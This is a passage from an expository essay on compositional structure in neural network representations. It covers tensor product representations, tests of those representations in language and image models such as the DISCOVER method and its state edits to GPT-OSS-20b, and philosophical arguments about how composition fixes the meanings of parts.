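The classifier may also succeed on PLANE without composition. According to the data set's page on Hugging Face, a rule assigns the correct answers based on the adjective's class and the type of question. A classifier that recognizes "small" and the type of question could therefore answer correctly without combining "small" with the noun. By the same rule, "a small mouse is a small animal" counts as a bad inference, though most people would accept it. Ross and colleagues think the task may be ill-defined because the same adjective can support different inferences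 with different nouns and in different contexts.

The models are old and small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters, and two of the four families specialize in code. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence of what today's models can do. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers show only that the information is present, not that the models use it.

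## Finding composition in the representations themselves

Dhar and colleagues trained classifiers that could predict answers about adjectives from a model's hidden states. But a classifier only needs the states for "yes" and "no" to differ in some way, so its success doesn't show how the states are organized. A stricter test is to write a formula that builds a vector from parts and check how well it predicts the network's actual vectors, including those for combinations not used to fit the formula. For sentences, the formula has to account for both the words and their arrangement.

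### The binding problem

The simplest formula adds up a vector for each word. Suppose that cats = (1, 2) and dogs = (3, 1), and leave out "chase", which would add the same amount to both of these sentences:

cats chase dogs = (1, 2) + (3, 1) = (4, 3)
dogs chase cats = (3, 1) + (1, 2) = (4, 3)

The sentences get the same vector, so it is impossible to tell from the vector who is chasing whom. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the task of recording which element goes with which position.

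A network could solve the problem with a separate vector for every combination of noun and role, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". With 80 nouns, that takes 160 vectors for subjects and objects alone, and the two vectors for "cats" need not have anything in common.

A tensor product representation (TPR), which Smolensky designed in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, builds the combinations from shared parts. The words are fillers and their positions are roles, and each filler and each role has its own vector. For example, the subject role could be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, which gives a matrix with one row for each number in the filler. The sum of the matrices for all the filler-role pairs represents the sentence.

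| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| dogs ⊗ object | (3, −3) | (1, −1) |
| **cats chase dogs** | (4, −2) | (3, 1) |
| dogs ⊗ subject | (3, 3) | (1, 1) |
| cats ⊗ object | (1, −1) | (2, −2) |
| **dogs chase cats** | (4, 2) | (3, −1) |

The two sentences now differ. To recover the subject of the first one, take the dot product of each row with (0.5, 0.5):

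(4, −2) · (0.5, 0.5) = 1
(3, 1) · (0.5, 0.5) = 2

The result, (1, 2), is the vector for "cats". The same calculation on the second sentence gives (3, 1), which is "dogs". This step, called unbinding, works because (0.5, 0.5) has a dot product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role, so the object drops out. A suitable vector exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. (Adding a role for the verb would therefore require role vectors of at least three numbers.)

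"Cats" contributes the same filler vector in both positions, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required of a symbol. But Smolensky designed TPRs by hand, and the question is whether today's networks learn anything similar.

### Parallelograms between sentences

If a network's vectors are TPRs, replacing one filler always changes them by the same amount, whatever the other positions contain. This predicts parallelograms between whole sequences, such as

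⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ = ⟨2 5 7⟩

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested analogies of this kind in small networks trained to copy or reverse sequences of numbers. The nearest vector was the right one 99.2% of the time, even with the input sequences allowed as answers. When inputs were allowed as answers in word analogies, the rule nearly always returned one of them.

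They also fitted TPRs to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The TPRs accounted for over 90% of the variation in the vectors of three embedding models, and over 60% in those of three language models. In ModernBERT, one of the embedding models, the offsets for sentence pairs with the same change of subject had an average cosine of 0.89 with each other. This is far higher than the roughly 0.3 for word inflection, though the sentences in each pair differed in only one word and shared a fixed template.

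A plain sum of word vectors also produces parallelograms, so they are not evidence of binding. Unbinding is a better test. Zhang and McCoy calculated separate linear probes for the subject, verb and object from a single fitted TPR. These probes were largely as accurate as probes trained separately for each position. The same filler vectors therefore worked for "actor" as subject and as object, which a plain sum could not have distinguished.

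### Combining before or after encoding

A TPR is one case of a more general idea. In mathematics, a homomorphism is a map that preserves an operation, so that combining two things and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map first and combining afterwards. The logarithm is an example, since log(xy) = log x + log y. Write E for a network's encoding. The corresponding condition is

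E(jump twice) = twice\*(E(jump))

where twice\* is an operation on vectors that must also take "walk" to "walk twice". The principle of compositionality has this form, with meanings in place of vectors.

The condition is trivial unless the operation is simple or also works for expressions that were not used to find it. Otherwise, if every expression has its own vector, one can always meet the condition with a table that lists the right output for each input.

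*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) turned the idea into a measure called homomorphism error. An and Du trained small transformers on a language like SCAN's, with instructions such as "jump twice then look", and then fitted operations that predict the vector of a combined expression from the vectors of its parts. The homomorphism error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual vectors, averaged over three kinds of operation.

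To vary how well the networks generalized, the researchers inserted up to 15 meaningless words, such as "foo" and "bar", into the training instructions. As they added more of these words, accuracy on new, longer instructions fell from about 47% to 42%, and the homomorphism error for "twice" and "thrice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve fitted to these results accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.73). The error for "then" hardly changed.

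This only weakly supports the claim that the measure predicts generalization. The curve spans only five percentage points, and the meaningless words could have raised the error and lowered the accuracy independently. An and Du also trained networks with a penalty for high error, which improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.023), so the relation may be more than a coincidence.

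The definition of the combined vector is a more serious problem. The combined vector for "jump twice" is the average of the two words' vectors inside the sentence. An operation that receives both vectors, as the one in the training penalty does, could reach zero error in any network by averaging them, so a low error might show only that the vectors were easy to fit.

### What networks that generalize have in common

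Image recognition provides better evidence for a link between structure and generalization. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to name two properties of a pictured object, such as its color and shape, and left some combinations out of the training data. When each property had three values and each value appeared in two training combinations, the networks named nearly all the properties correctly in familiar combinations. On new combinations, accuracy at recognizing colored digits fell by around 78%. With four times as many training images of the same combinations, the drops were still 60 to 80%.

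Showing the networks more of the possible combinations did help. Uselis and colleagues measured how closely each image's vector matched the sum of one vector for its first property and one for its second:

E(red square) ≈ red + square

Networks trained on fewer than 10% of the combinations learned features that separated the values poorly. When networks were trained on roughly 25 to 75% of the combinations, a linear probe trained on all of them could read both properties perfectly, but the networks were right on only 60 to 80% of new combinations. Once training covered more than 75%, sums accounted for over 80% of the variation in the vectors, and the vectors for the two properties were nearly at right angles. Accuracy on new combinations was then above 90% for most of the data sets.

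The middle stage is a case of readable information without the additive structure. Additive structure helps because it makes new combinations predictable from old ones. If the vectors are exact sums, then

red square = red circle + blue square − blue circle

and a classifier can handle red squares without having seen any. Uselis and colleagues prove that two training combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to get all the others right, provided that the vectors are exact sums and the parts are sufficiently independent.

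They applied this idea to large pretrained models by estimating each property's vectors from two combinations per value. The best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one property in every data set but did much worse on other properties. CLIP was strongest on color, and DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, was strongest on shape.

The experiment does not establish that the additive structure causes the generalization, since wider training improved both. It also avoids the binding problem by showing only one object at a time. A picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same sum, red + square + blue + circle, as a picture of a blue square and a red circle.

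### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for TPRs in networks that nobody had designed to use them. Their method, DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. They take a trained network, such as one that turns the list Q M Z into Z M Q. Its first half encodes the list as a vector, and its second half, the decoder, writes the answer from that vector.
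2. They train a separate model that receives the list as pairs of fillers and roles. It computes W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b, where f and r are the vectors for fillers and roles. Training adjusts these vectors, W and b until the output is as close as possible to the network's own vector.
3. They give the decoder the formula's vector instead of the network's and count how often the entire answer is still correct.

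W and b are needed because a network may store a TPR in stretched or rotated form, and because a TPR is a matrix while the network's encoding is a single list of numbers.

The experimenters have to specify the roles. McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes for lists of up to six letters. The table shows the roles each scheme assigns to the list Q M Z C.

| Scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Possible roles |
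|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 6 |
| Right-to-left | 4th from end | 3rd from end | 2nd from end | last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | 1st of 4 | 2nd of 4 | 3rd of 4 | 4th of 4 | 21 |
| Neighbors | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end | 729 |
| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

They trained ten copies of a recurrent network to reverse lists. With bidirectional roles, the decoder gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time in every copy. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, but left-to-right roles did poorly, although they too identify every list uniquely. This difference makes sense because reversing a list depends on each letter's distance from the end.

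The pattern held for four types of network and three tasks: copying, reversing, and alternating letters from the two ends of the list. Bidirectional roles averaged 97.3% in the worst of the 12 cases and over 99% in the rest. They always beat the neighbor scheme, which has many more numbers to adjust, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the fits.

The bag-of-words scheme gives every letter the same role, so it can record which letters are present but not their order. It failed on all three tasks, but it worked reasonably well when McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the original order is irrelevant. The method's results therefore depend on what the task requires, and it doesn't find word order or letter order in every network.

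### Seven language models

A language model produces a hidden state for each token rather than a single vector for the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues therefore analyzed the state at the final period, where a left-to-right model first has the whole sentence available. They trained new decoders to reproduce the sentence from that state, then gave the decoders tensor product representations (TPRs) in its place.

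The seven models were Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. With roles for subject, verb and object, the decoders reproduced every sentence of the form "The spy helped the poet" from its TPR. For lists of three to five nouns, bidirectional roles did about as well as the models' real states. Defining each noun's role by the preceding noun worked substantially worse, even with 301 roles instead of 12.

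For more varied sentences, bidirectional roles clearly worked better than roles based on grammar, such as "adjective describing the subject", even when the decoder had to write out the sentence's grammatical structure. The state at the period seems to record mainly word order.

These results do not show that the language models use the structure, because the decoders were new. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced states inside GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, while it worked on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of rewriting sentences, such as turning them into the passive. At all 25 layers, they substituted the formula's vectors for the states of every token that varied between problems, so the model had to produce its answer from those vectors.

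The best scheme used task-specific roles, such as "second letter in list x" or "adjective describing the object", and assumed that each token's state encodes that token and all earlier ones. The model's accuracy under this scheme stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task. Schemes in which each state encodes only its own token generally did worse, so each state appears to combine several filler-role pairs.

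The task-specific scheme had more roles than its closest rival in five of the six tasks, which could explain some of its advantage. On the syllogism task, it had fewer roles (1,772 versus 1,956) and still performed better.

### Editing one filler or one role

If a representation is a sum of pairs, one can remove a pair and add another. In the example with small numbers, let mice = (2, 0). To change "cats chase dogs" into "mice chase dogs", subtract cats ⊗ subject and add mice ⊗ subject:

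First row: (4, −2) − (1, 1) + (2, 2) = (5, −1)
Second row: (3, 1) − (2, 2) + (0, 0) = (1, −1)

Unbinding the subject now gives (2, 0), which is "mice". Unbinding the object, with (0.5, −0.5), still gives (3, 1), which is "dogs".

McCoy and colleagues made edits of this kind to GPT-OSS's real states, using pairs computed from the fitted formula. For instance, in the problem −2 + 3 × −4, they replaced 3 with 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. This type of edit worked 97.8% of the time. The average success rate across 31 types of edit, with 100 attempts at each, was 90.3%.

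Some edits kept the filler but changed its role. One edit to "The economists stopped the polite tourists" subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. The model should then behave as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In a task of putting sentences into the present tense, moving an adjective worked 98.0% of the time, and moving a relative clause worked 95.8% of the time. Moving the clause sometimes required changing a verb in it from singular to plural.

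These edits might have changed only a word's place in the sequence. To check this, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits that both moved an adjective from the fifth word of a sentence to the eighth, or back, but between different grammatical positions:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

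If position in the sequence were all that mattered, the change computed for one sentence should work on the other. Changes succeeded at least 94% of the time when applied to the kind of sentence they were computed for. When McCoy and colleagues swapped the changes, they succeeded at most 7% of the time in sentences like these. With relative clauses, swapped changes worked up to 61% of the time, so word order still has some influence there.

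They also tried editing only the word's own state, without changing its traces in later tokens. This usually still worked for replacing one word with another, but much less well for moving a word. So a word's identity seems to be stored mostly in its own state, while information about structure is spread over several tokens.

The edits are stronger evidence of use than the probes, because they change the model's answers in ways that the formula predicts. They also had to pass a stricter test than the edits to GPT-J's facts, which counted as successes if the model's next word was right. Here the model had to produce the answer to the whole altered problem.

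### Combinations withheld from the formula

Even a close fit and successful edits don't establish whether the representation of "cats as subject" consists of two parts, because the formula can fit an unrelated vector for every pair of filler and role. In that case, the tensor product contributes nothing to the fit.

McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with a network they built to encode each pair of letter and position as a separate random vector. DISCOVER fitted it well. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found the same problem with a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Earlier work had found 192 directions in the model's hidden states, three for each of the 64 squares, corresponding to the square being empty, occupied by the current player or occupied by the opponent. Lee and colleagues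 showed that they could replace these directions with 64 vectors for squares and three for their contents, and read the board with 99% accuracy. But their method also reached 99% on artificial states built from a separate random vector for every combination of square and contents.

Lee and colleagues' best evidence that the structure comes from the Othello model is how the squares' vectors are arranged. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to squares touching that square on the board, a much higher share than with the random vectors. They still decline to claim that the model itself stores the board as a tensor product representation (TPR).

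To test whether the vectors for these pairs have parts, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs when fitting the formula. For example, they might leave out C in third place but include C in other places and other letters in third place. The network itself had trained on all the combinations. If it encodes C in third place as a product of C and third place, the formula should predict the withheld vector correctly. If it gives the pair an arbitrary vector of its own, the formula can't predict that vector from the other pairs.

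The formula could still get some answers right by elimination. If the pairs for A, C and D are withheld, the decoder can still place M, Q and W in the list A M C D Q W, which leaves three letters for three gaps. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to fill them, so guessing succeeds one time in six. With n withheld pairs, the chance is 1/n!, which is 100% for one pair and about 4% for four, so only lists with several withheld pairs are informative.

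The formula failed completely on withheld pairs in the network that McCoy and colleagues had built with random vectors, as it should have. In the middle layers of all seven language models, it did substantially better than the baseline on both lists and sentences. It also beat the baseline on five of GPT-OSS's six tasks.

Arithmetic was the exception. In the runs used to choose settings, accuracy on problems with two withheld pairs was 43%, below the 50% expected from elimination. Replacing 3 with 8 had worked almost every time, but the examples used to fit the formula had already included both digits in that position. A successful edit therefore does not show that digits and positions are separate parts of the representation.

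The results also depend on a penalty that encourages the formula to use few dimensions for its fillers and roles. In the three language models where McCoy and colleagues tested the formula with and without the penalty, accuracy on examples with five withheld pairs was 86 to 90% with it and 0% without it. The formula readily memorizes pairs when it can, so a good fit to familiar pairs proves little. The need for a penalty doesn't undermine the result, because no penalty could help the formula predict arbitrary vectors.

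### Limits of the method

Because McCoy and colleagues supply the roles, DISCOVER can test a proposed structure but not find one nobody has thought of. A successful fit shows that a role scheme includes what the decoder needs, but the scheme may also make distinctions that are absent from the network. For example, if a network records only each letter's distance from the start, bidirectional roles will still fit it perfectly, because the formula can ignore the distance from the end.

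A successful fit with DISCOVER also does not show that a network uses tensor products. Several other schemes combine fillers and roles into vectors, and DISCOVER cannot distinguish among the major ones because they are all special cases of a TPR followed by a linear map. McCoy and colleagues do not regard this as a problem because they are interested in what the schemes have in common, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to assign a meaning to each part. They also do not explain how a network computes its vectors, and most networks have no component that calculates tensor products.

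The tasks all follow rules without exceptions, so a short program could reverse a list or rewrite these sentences. The experiments do not cover most uses of language, which mix rules with exceptions and likelihoods.

Finally, the match is approximate, as the 9.7% of failed edits show. McCoy and colleagues take this as support for a position between the two sides of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them. On the varied sentences, the decoder for GPT-OSS's middle layer reproduced 71% of sentences from the model's real states but 96% from the TPRs, even though it had trained only on the real states. They conclude that the real states contain a noisy version of the structure and that the formula removes the noise.

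That explanation is plausible, but the formula receives the words of the sentence directly, so it can supply a word that GPT-OSS's state has partly lost. The 96% measures how well the decoder can read the idealized structure. It does not mean that the state at the period contains 96% of the sentences.

### Why such networks can still fail on new combinations

The networks in Kim and Linzen's tests often failed when "hedgehog" moved from subject to object, though networks that build representations from reusable parts might be expected to handle new combinations easily. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop compositional representations only for combinations that appear in its training data.

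They illustrate this with word2vec, which is a lookup table of word vectors. Nothing in its design forces related words to have related vectors. Suppose training arranges the vectors so that king − man + woman equals queen exactly. If "queen" is then removed from the training text but kept in the table, training never adjusts its vector, which keeps its arbitrary starting values. The other words still form their parallelograms, and king − man + woman still gives the vector "queen" should have, but the table contains a different one. An observer who examined only the trained words would find perfect compositional structure, even though the system cannot extend it to a new word.

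The withheld pairs do not rule this out for language models. McCoy and colleagues withheld those pairs from the formula but not from the networks, which could have learned them in training. Their test shows whether the representations of known combinations share parts. Kim and Linzen withheld combinations from the networks' training data, which tests whether a network can use such parts to represent a new combination.

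McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the explanation also applies to networks that compute their vectors from the input instead of looking them up in a table. T5's trouble with nouns that had been given new vectors fits the explanation, since training on other words had done little to shape those vectors. The finding that image networks developed additive representations only after seeing most of the combinations fits it too. A direct test would keep "hedgehog" out of the object position during training, then compare the network's vector for "The baby liked the hedgehog" with the one that a TPR predicts. If the two differed, the network would have failed to build the representation, but if they matched and the answer was still wrong, the problem would be in how the rest of the network uses it.

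## How far composition fixes the meanings of parts

McCoy and colleagues' edits suggest that GPT-OSS-20b builds its representations from reusable parts on a few tasks. Under certain conditions, the way such parts combine determines which of them share a meaning, but not what any of them is about.

### The symmetries of the analogy square

The equation king − man + woman = queen can be rearranged as

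king + woman = queen + man

Put the four words at the corners of a square:

man = (0, 0), woman = (0, 1), king = (1, 0), queen = (1, 1)

Here the first number seems to represent royalty and the second gender. If we exchange the vectors for "king" and "woman", both sides of the equation still add up to (1, 1), but the step from man to woman is now (1, 0), so the first number represents gender and the second royalty.

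There are 24 ways to assign the four words to the four corners. The equation holds whenever "king" and "woman" are at opposite corners. "King" can go at any of the four corners, "woman" must go opposite it, and the other two words can be arranged in two ways, so the equation holds for eight of the 24 assignments. In four of those eight, gender and royalty are swapped, so the equation cannot determine which direction is gender.

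Further facts about the vectors reduce this freedom. If "king" must also be closer to "queen" than to "man", and we stretch the square into a rectangle to allow this, only four assignments remain. If we instead add "actor" and "actress", there are 720 ways to assign the six words to six vectors, and only 12 preserve all three parallelograms, provided the vectors form no others. We can no longer swap gender with the other attribute, because gender has two values and the other attribute now has three. But exchanging the male and female word in every pair still preserves all the equations, so the equations do not determine which end of the gender direction is female.

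### Swapping what names refer to

The philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam found a similar freedom in language. According to Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, Quine's favorite argument for it used proxy functions, which replace each object with another. Williams (2007), in *The price of inscrutability*, gives an example in which Billy and the Taj Mahal trade places. In a world with only these two objects, it works like this:

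| | Usual interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Billy" refers to | Billy | the Taj Mahal |
| "The Taj Mahal" refers to | the Taj Mahal | Billy |
| "Is running" applies to | Billy | the Taj Mahal |
| "Is smaller than" applies to | Billy and the Taj Mahal, in that order | the Taj Mahal and Billy, in that order |

On the swapped interpretation, "Billy is running" is still true, because "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "is running" applies to it. "The Taj Mahal is running" is still false, and "Billy is smaller than the Taj Mahal" is still true. Sentences formed from these with "and", "or" and "not" also keep their truth values, because those depend only on the truth values of their parts.

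The conclusion that there is no fact about what "Billy" refers to follows only with the further premise that an interpretation is correct as long as it gets whole sentences right. Putnam did not accept the conclusion. He thought it reduced metaphysical realism to absurdity, as PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument* explains. According to metaphysical realism, even a theory that passed every possible test could be false.

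Adding words to the language does not help fix meanings here, because we can reinterpret each new predicate along with the others. It helped with the square because new words gave us more equations to satisfy while addition stayed fixed. The philosopher Vann McGee objected that Billy might have existed without the Taj Mahal, in which case "Billy" would refer to something that did not exist. Williams agrees that the consequence is strange but proves that swaps still work in a framework rich enough for sentences about what might have been.

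Williams nevertheless thinks the conclusion has unacceptable consequences. An extended version of the argument implies there is no fact about whether a word keeps the same referent from one moment to the next. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's inference about turtles, rabbits and Ferraris is reliable only if "rabbits" refers to the same animals in both premises. The argument therefore casts doubt on whether meanings are stable, as well as on their link to the world.

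### The same freedom in a network

A network's hidden states have a similar freedom, since multiplying them all by an invertible matrix M changes nothing in its behavior if the next layer undoes the multiplication. For example, let M replace the two numbers in each vector with their sum and their difference. The original square becomes

man = (0, 0), woman = (1, −1), king = (1, 1), queen = (2, 0)

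If the next layer originally used the second number to choose between "he" and "she", it can now use half the difference between the two numbers, which is still 0 for "man" and "king" and 1 for "woman" and "queen". The network behaves identically, and the words still form a parallelogram, but neither number represents gender or royalty by itself. For the same reason, the filler and role vectors in a fitted tensor product representation (TPR) are not unique.

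Some steps in a network limit this freedom. If a step turns negative numbers into zero, the new vector for "woman" becomes (1, 0), and half the difference is 0.5 instead of 1. Around such a step, a linear layer can generally undo only changes that reorder the numbers or multiply them by positive constants.

A change of coordinates produces a different network, whereas swapping Billy and the Taj Mahal reinterprets the same words. But we can also reinterpret a network without changing it. If it answers "Is Billy running?" using one vector for the name and another for the verb, we can take the name's vector to stand for the Taj Mahal and reinterpret the verb's vector so that all the network's correct answers remain correct.

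### Zadrozny's theorem

The permutation argument concerns what the words of a language refer to, and it assumes that the language is compositional. In *From compositional to systematic semantics* (1994), Zadrozny proved that one can re-encode any assignment of meanings as a compositional one. This cast doubt on whether calling a language compositional tells us anything about it.

The new meaning of a word is, in effect, a table. The table for "high" might contain:

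- on its own: the ordinary meaning of "high"
- before "wall": a tall wall
- before "seas": the open sea

To interpret "high seas", one looks up "seas" in the table for "high". This makes an idiom compositional, because in mathematics a table that lists one output for each input is a function like any other. In general, if m(s) is the original meaning of an expression s, Zadrozny constructs a new meaning μ(s) such that

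μ(s t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s)

The first equation makes the new meaning of a whole the result of applying the new meaning of one part to the new meaning of the other. The second ensures that one can always recover the original meaning from the new one. Zadrozny points out that one could even start from meanings for individual letters.

Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, objects that Zadrozny's re-encoding avoids the problem by changing the meanings. "A man is walking in the park" is true in the same circumstances as "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park". But adding "He whistles" to each produces passages with different meanings, because only the first sentence introduces a man for "he" to refer to. So if a sentence's meaning is the set of circumstances in which it is true, the meanings of the sentences do not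 determine the meaning of the passage. Some linguists responded with a new theory, in which a sentence's meaning includes how it affects the interpretation of later sentences, whereas Zadrozny's construction just gives the two opening sentences different tables.

Westerståhl adds that, if such changes are allowed, any language can be made compositional much more easily by taking each expression's new meaning to be the expression itself paired with its old meaning. No two expressions then have the same meaning, so there are no synonyms whose substitution could change the meaning of a whole.

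Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, reply that linguists often replace simple meanings with functions, and that one version of the construction gives the same new meaning to expressions that are interchangeable everywhere. If two expressions are not interchangeable, they argue, any compositional assignment must give them different meanings. They are right, but this also means that an assignment that gives them the same meaning is not compositional. So a particular assignment of meanings may fail to be compositional, even though some compositional re-encoding always exists.

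Westerståhl's easy construction also explains why a network that gives every expression its own vector trivially satisfies An and Du's homomorphism condition when the operations are unrestricted.

### Restricting composition to simple rules

Zadrozny's own remedy is to allow only certain functions. Suppose that we build numerals by adding digits on the right. The value of the new numeral is 10N + D, where N is the value of the old numeral and D is the digit, so adding 7 to 4 gives 47. If we add digits on the left, the contribution of a digit depends on how many digits follow it. A 4 is worth 40 in front of 7 but 400 in front of 72. Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in N and D gives the right value for every numeral. (If numerals can begin with zero, as they can in Zadrozny's example, no function works at all, because 7 and 07 have the same value but 47 and 407 do not.)

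Zadrozny's later paper *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* proposes defining compositional semantics as the simplest semantics that obeys the principle of compositionality. This definition would favor a short rule over a long table, at least when both assign the required meanings.

With such a restriction, a network can fail to be compositional. Ten adjectives and ten nouns make 100 phrases. If every phrase vector is the sum of an adjective vector and a noun vector, the phrase vectors must satisfy 9 × 9 = 81 independent parallelogram equations, whereas a single analogy provides one. Uselis and colleagues therefore made a real discovery when they found additive structure in image networks, as did McCoy and colleagues when they successfully predicted withheld pairs of fillers and roles.

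But simplicity does not single out the right meanings. If we add digits on the left, the rule 10N + D is still simple and compositional, but numerals are read backwards, so "47" means 74. To reject that reading, we need to know what people use "47" for. Similarly, the swapped interpretation of "Billy is running" combines a name with a predicate by the same rule as the usual one.

### From whole sentences to their parts

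Gottlob Frege suggested in 1884 that the parts of a sentence get their meanings from the meaning of the whole. He wrote that "It suffices if the sentence as a whole has a meaning", as translated by Werning in *Compositionality, Context, Categories and the Indeterminacy of Translation*. Philosophers call this idea the context principle. Werning takes it to imply that two words differ in meaning only if exchanging them changes the meaning of at least one sentence.

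The logician Wilfrid Hodges proved in 2001 that this idea can determine which parts share a meaning. Westerståhl, in *On the Compositional Extension Problem*, states the conditions. The meanings we start with must be compositional, and every expression must occur in at least one expression whose meaning we know. Expressions with the same meaning must also be interchangeable without producing nonsense. There is then exactly one way to extend the sameness of meaning to all expressions so that

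p and q have the same meaning if and only if replacing p with q, or q with p, never makes a meaningful whole meaningless and never changes its meaning.

The whole can be any expression whose meaning we started with. The requirement about nonsense, known as the Husserl property, is disputable. Werning discusses "likely" and "probable", which seem to mean the same in "It is likely that Alex will leave" and "It is probable that Alex will leave". But "Alex is likely to leave" is normal English and "Alex is probable to leave" is not. A defender of the property must either deny that the two words are synonyms or say that the odd sentence is meaningful but ungrammatical.

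Hodges's theorem is compatible with the permutation argument. If "Billy" and "William" are interchangeable everywhere, they have the same meaning under the theorem. They still have the same meaning under the swapped interpretation, but both refer to the Taj Mahal. The theorem determines only which words contribute the same meaning and which contribute different ones, so anything that preserves those relations can serve as the meanings.

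Quine held that evidence about whole sentences does not settle how to translate their parts. Werning argues against him, starting from Quine's own stimulus meanings, the patterns of sensory stimulation that would lead people to accept or reject a sentence such as "There is a rabbit". He uses Hodges's theorem to argue that these determine the meanings of the words, but only up to isomorphism, which here means that they fix which words share a meaning but not what that meaning is. Kupffer, in *An Unintentional Defense of the Indeterminacy of Meaning?*, replies that the theorem does not solve Quine's problem and that Werning's methods support Quine. At least for reference, knowing which words share a meaning does not settle whether a word refers to Billy or the Taj Mahal.

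Fixing the meanings of new expressions from those of known ones is harder still. Westerståhl considers a fragment of a language that includes all the parts of its own expressions and has a compositional assignment of meanings. Such an assignment always has a compositional extension to the whole language, and usually has many. If the fragment also has the Husserl property, one of these extensions gives every expression outside the fragment the same meaning. So a network trained on "A hedgehog ate the cake" cannot work out what "The baby liked the hedgehog" means from compositionality alone. It also needs to treat "hedgehog" by the rule it learned for other nouns.

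### Adding links to inputs and outputs

Inputs and outputs can break symmetries that composition leaves in place. If a network has to continue "woman" with "she", swapping the vectors for "king" and "woman" will cause errors unless later layers change too. We can identify the gender direction as the one that makes the network choose "she", whatever coordinates the network uses. This shows what the direction does in the network, but not whether it represents women or only the use of a pronoun.

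Many philosophers would rule out the Taj Mahal as the referent of "Billy" by appealing to causes, because Billy, and not the Taj Mahal, is the source of people's use of the name. Putnam objected that any such requirement is just more theory, since we would state it in words such as "cause", and a swap could reinterpret those words too. Lewis (1984) answers in *Putnam's Paradox* that an interpretation must assign referents that actually have the required causal links, rather than merely make our statement about causes true.

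Lewis preferred a different constraint, that words tend to refer to natural classes of things rather than arbitrary collections. Under the swapped interpretation, "is running" applies in the real world to the Taj Mahal and to everything that runs except Billy, which is a much less natural class than the things that run. Williams argues elsewhere that this solution requires a controversial view of which properties are fundamental. But researchers who label a direction "gender" already rely on a preference of this kind, because their data would also fit countless arbitrary classes that differ only in untested cases.

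A camera could causally link a network to Billy by activating a particular vector when Billy is in view. This link is evidence that the vector represents Billy rather than the Taj Mahal, but the vector also responds to light reaching the camera and to patterns in the image. A theory of content has to explain why the vector would represent Billy rather than one of these other causes.

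## Theories of content applied to network representations

The claim that a vector represents Billy is an interpretation, and something has to make it correct. Philosophers distinguish semantic theories, which specify what expressions mean, from metasemantic theories, which explain why they mean it (*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, 2026). Rival metasemantic theories appeal to conceptual role, matching structure, causal history or function, and they differ on whether compositional structure is evidence of meaning.

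Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, assign meanings to vectors and matrices by interpretation alone. In their scheme, a vector refers to an object and each position in it stands for a property, so the number at a position is the object's value for that property. Matrices specify how to keep, replace or combine the properties of the input, and do not refer to anything themselves. In a residual connection, a transformer adds a layer's output to the layer's input. Giunti and Garavaglia treat one vector as the thing to transform and the other as the instruction for transforming it, although the arithmetic does not settle this interpretation, since addition gives the same result in either order.

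They state that the scheme assumes that some vectors represent objects and does not explain why they do. One could write a similar interpretation for the random vectors in the first section's word counter, in which the vector for "Anna" refers to Anna.

### Meaning as a role among other states

Conceptual role semantics is the theory most favorable to composition as evidence of meaning. It holds that a concept gets its meaning from how a thinker uses it with other concepts. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) use the theory to answer Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argue that text alone cannot teach a system what words mean. In Bender and Koller's example, a clever octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and takes over one side of the conversation. The octopus can send sensible messages about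 coconuts but could not recognize one.

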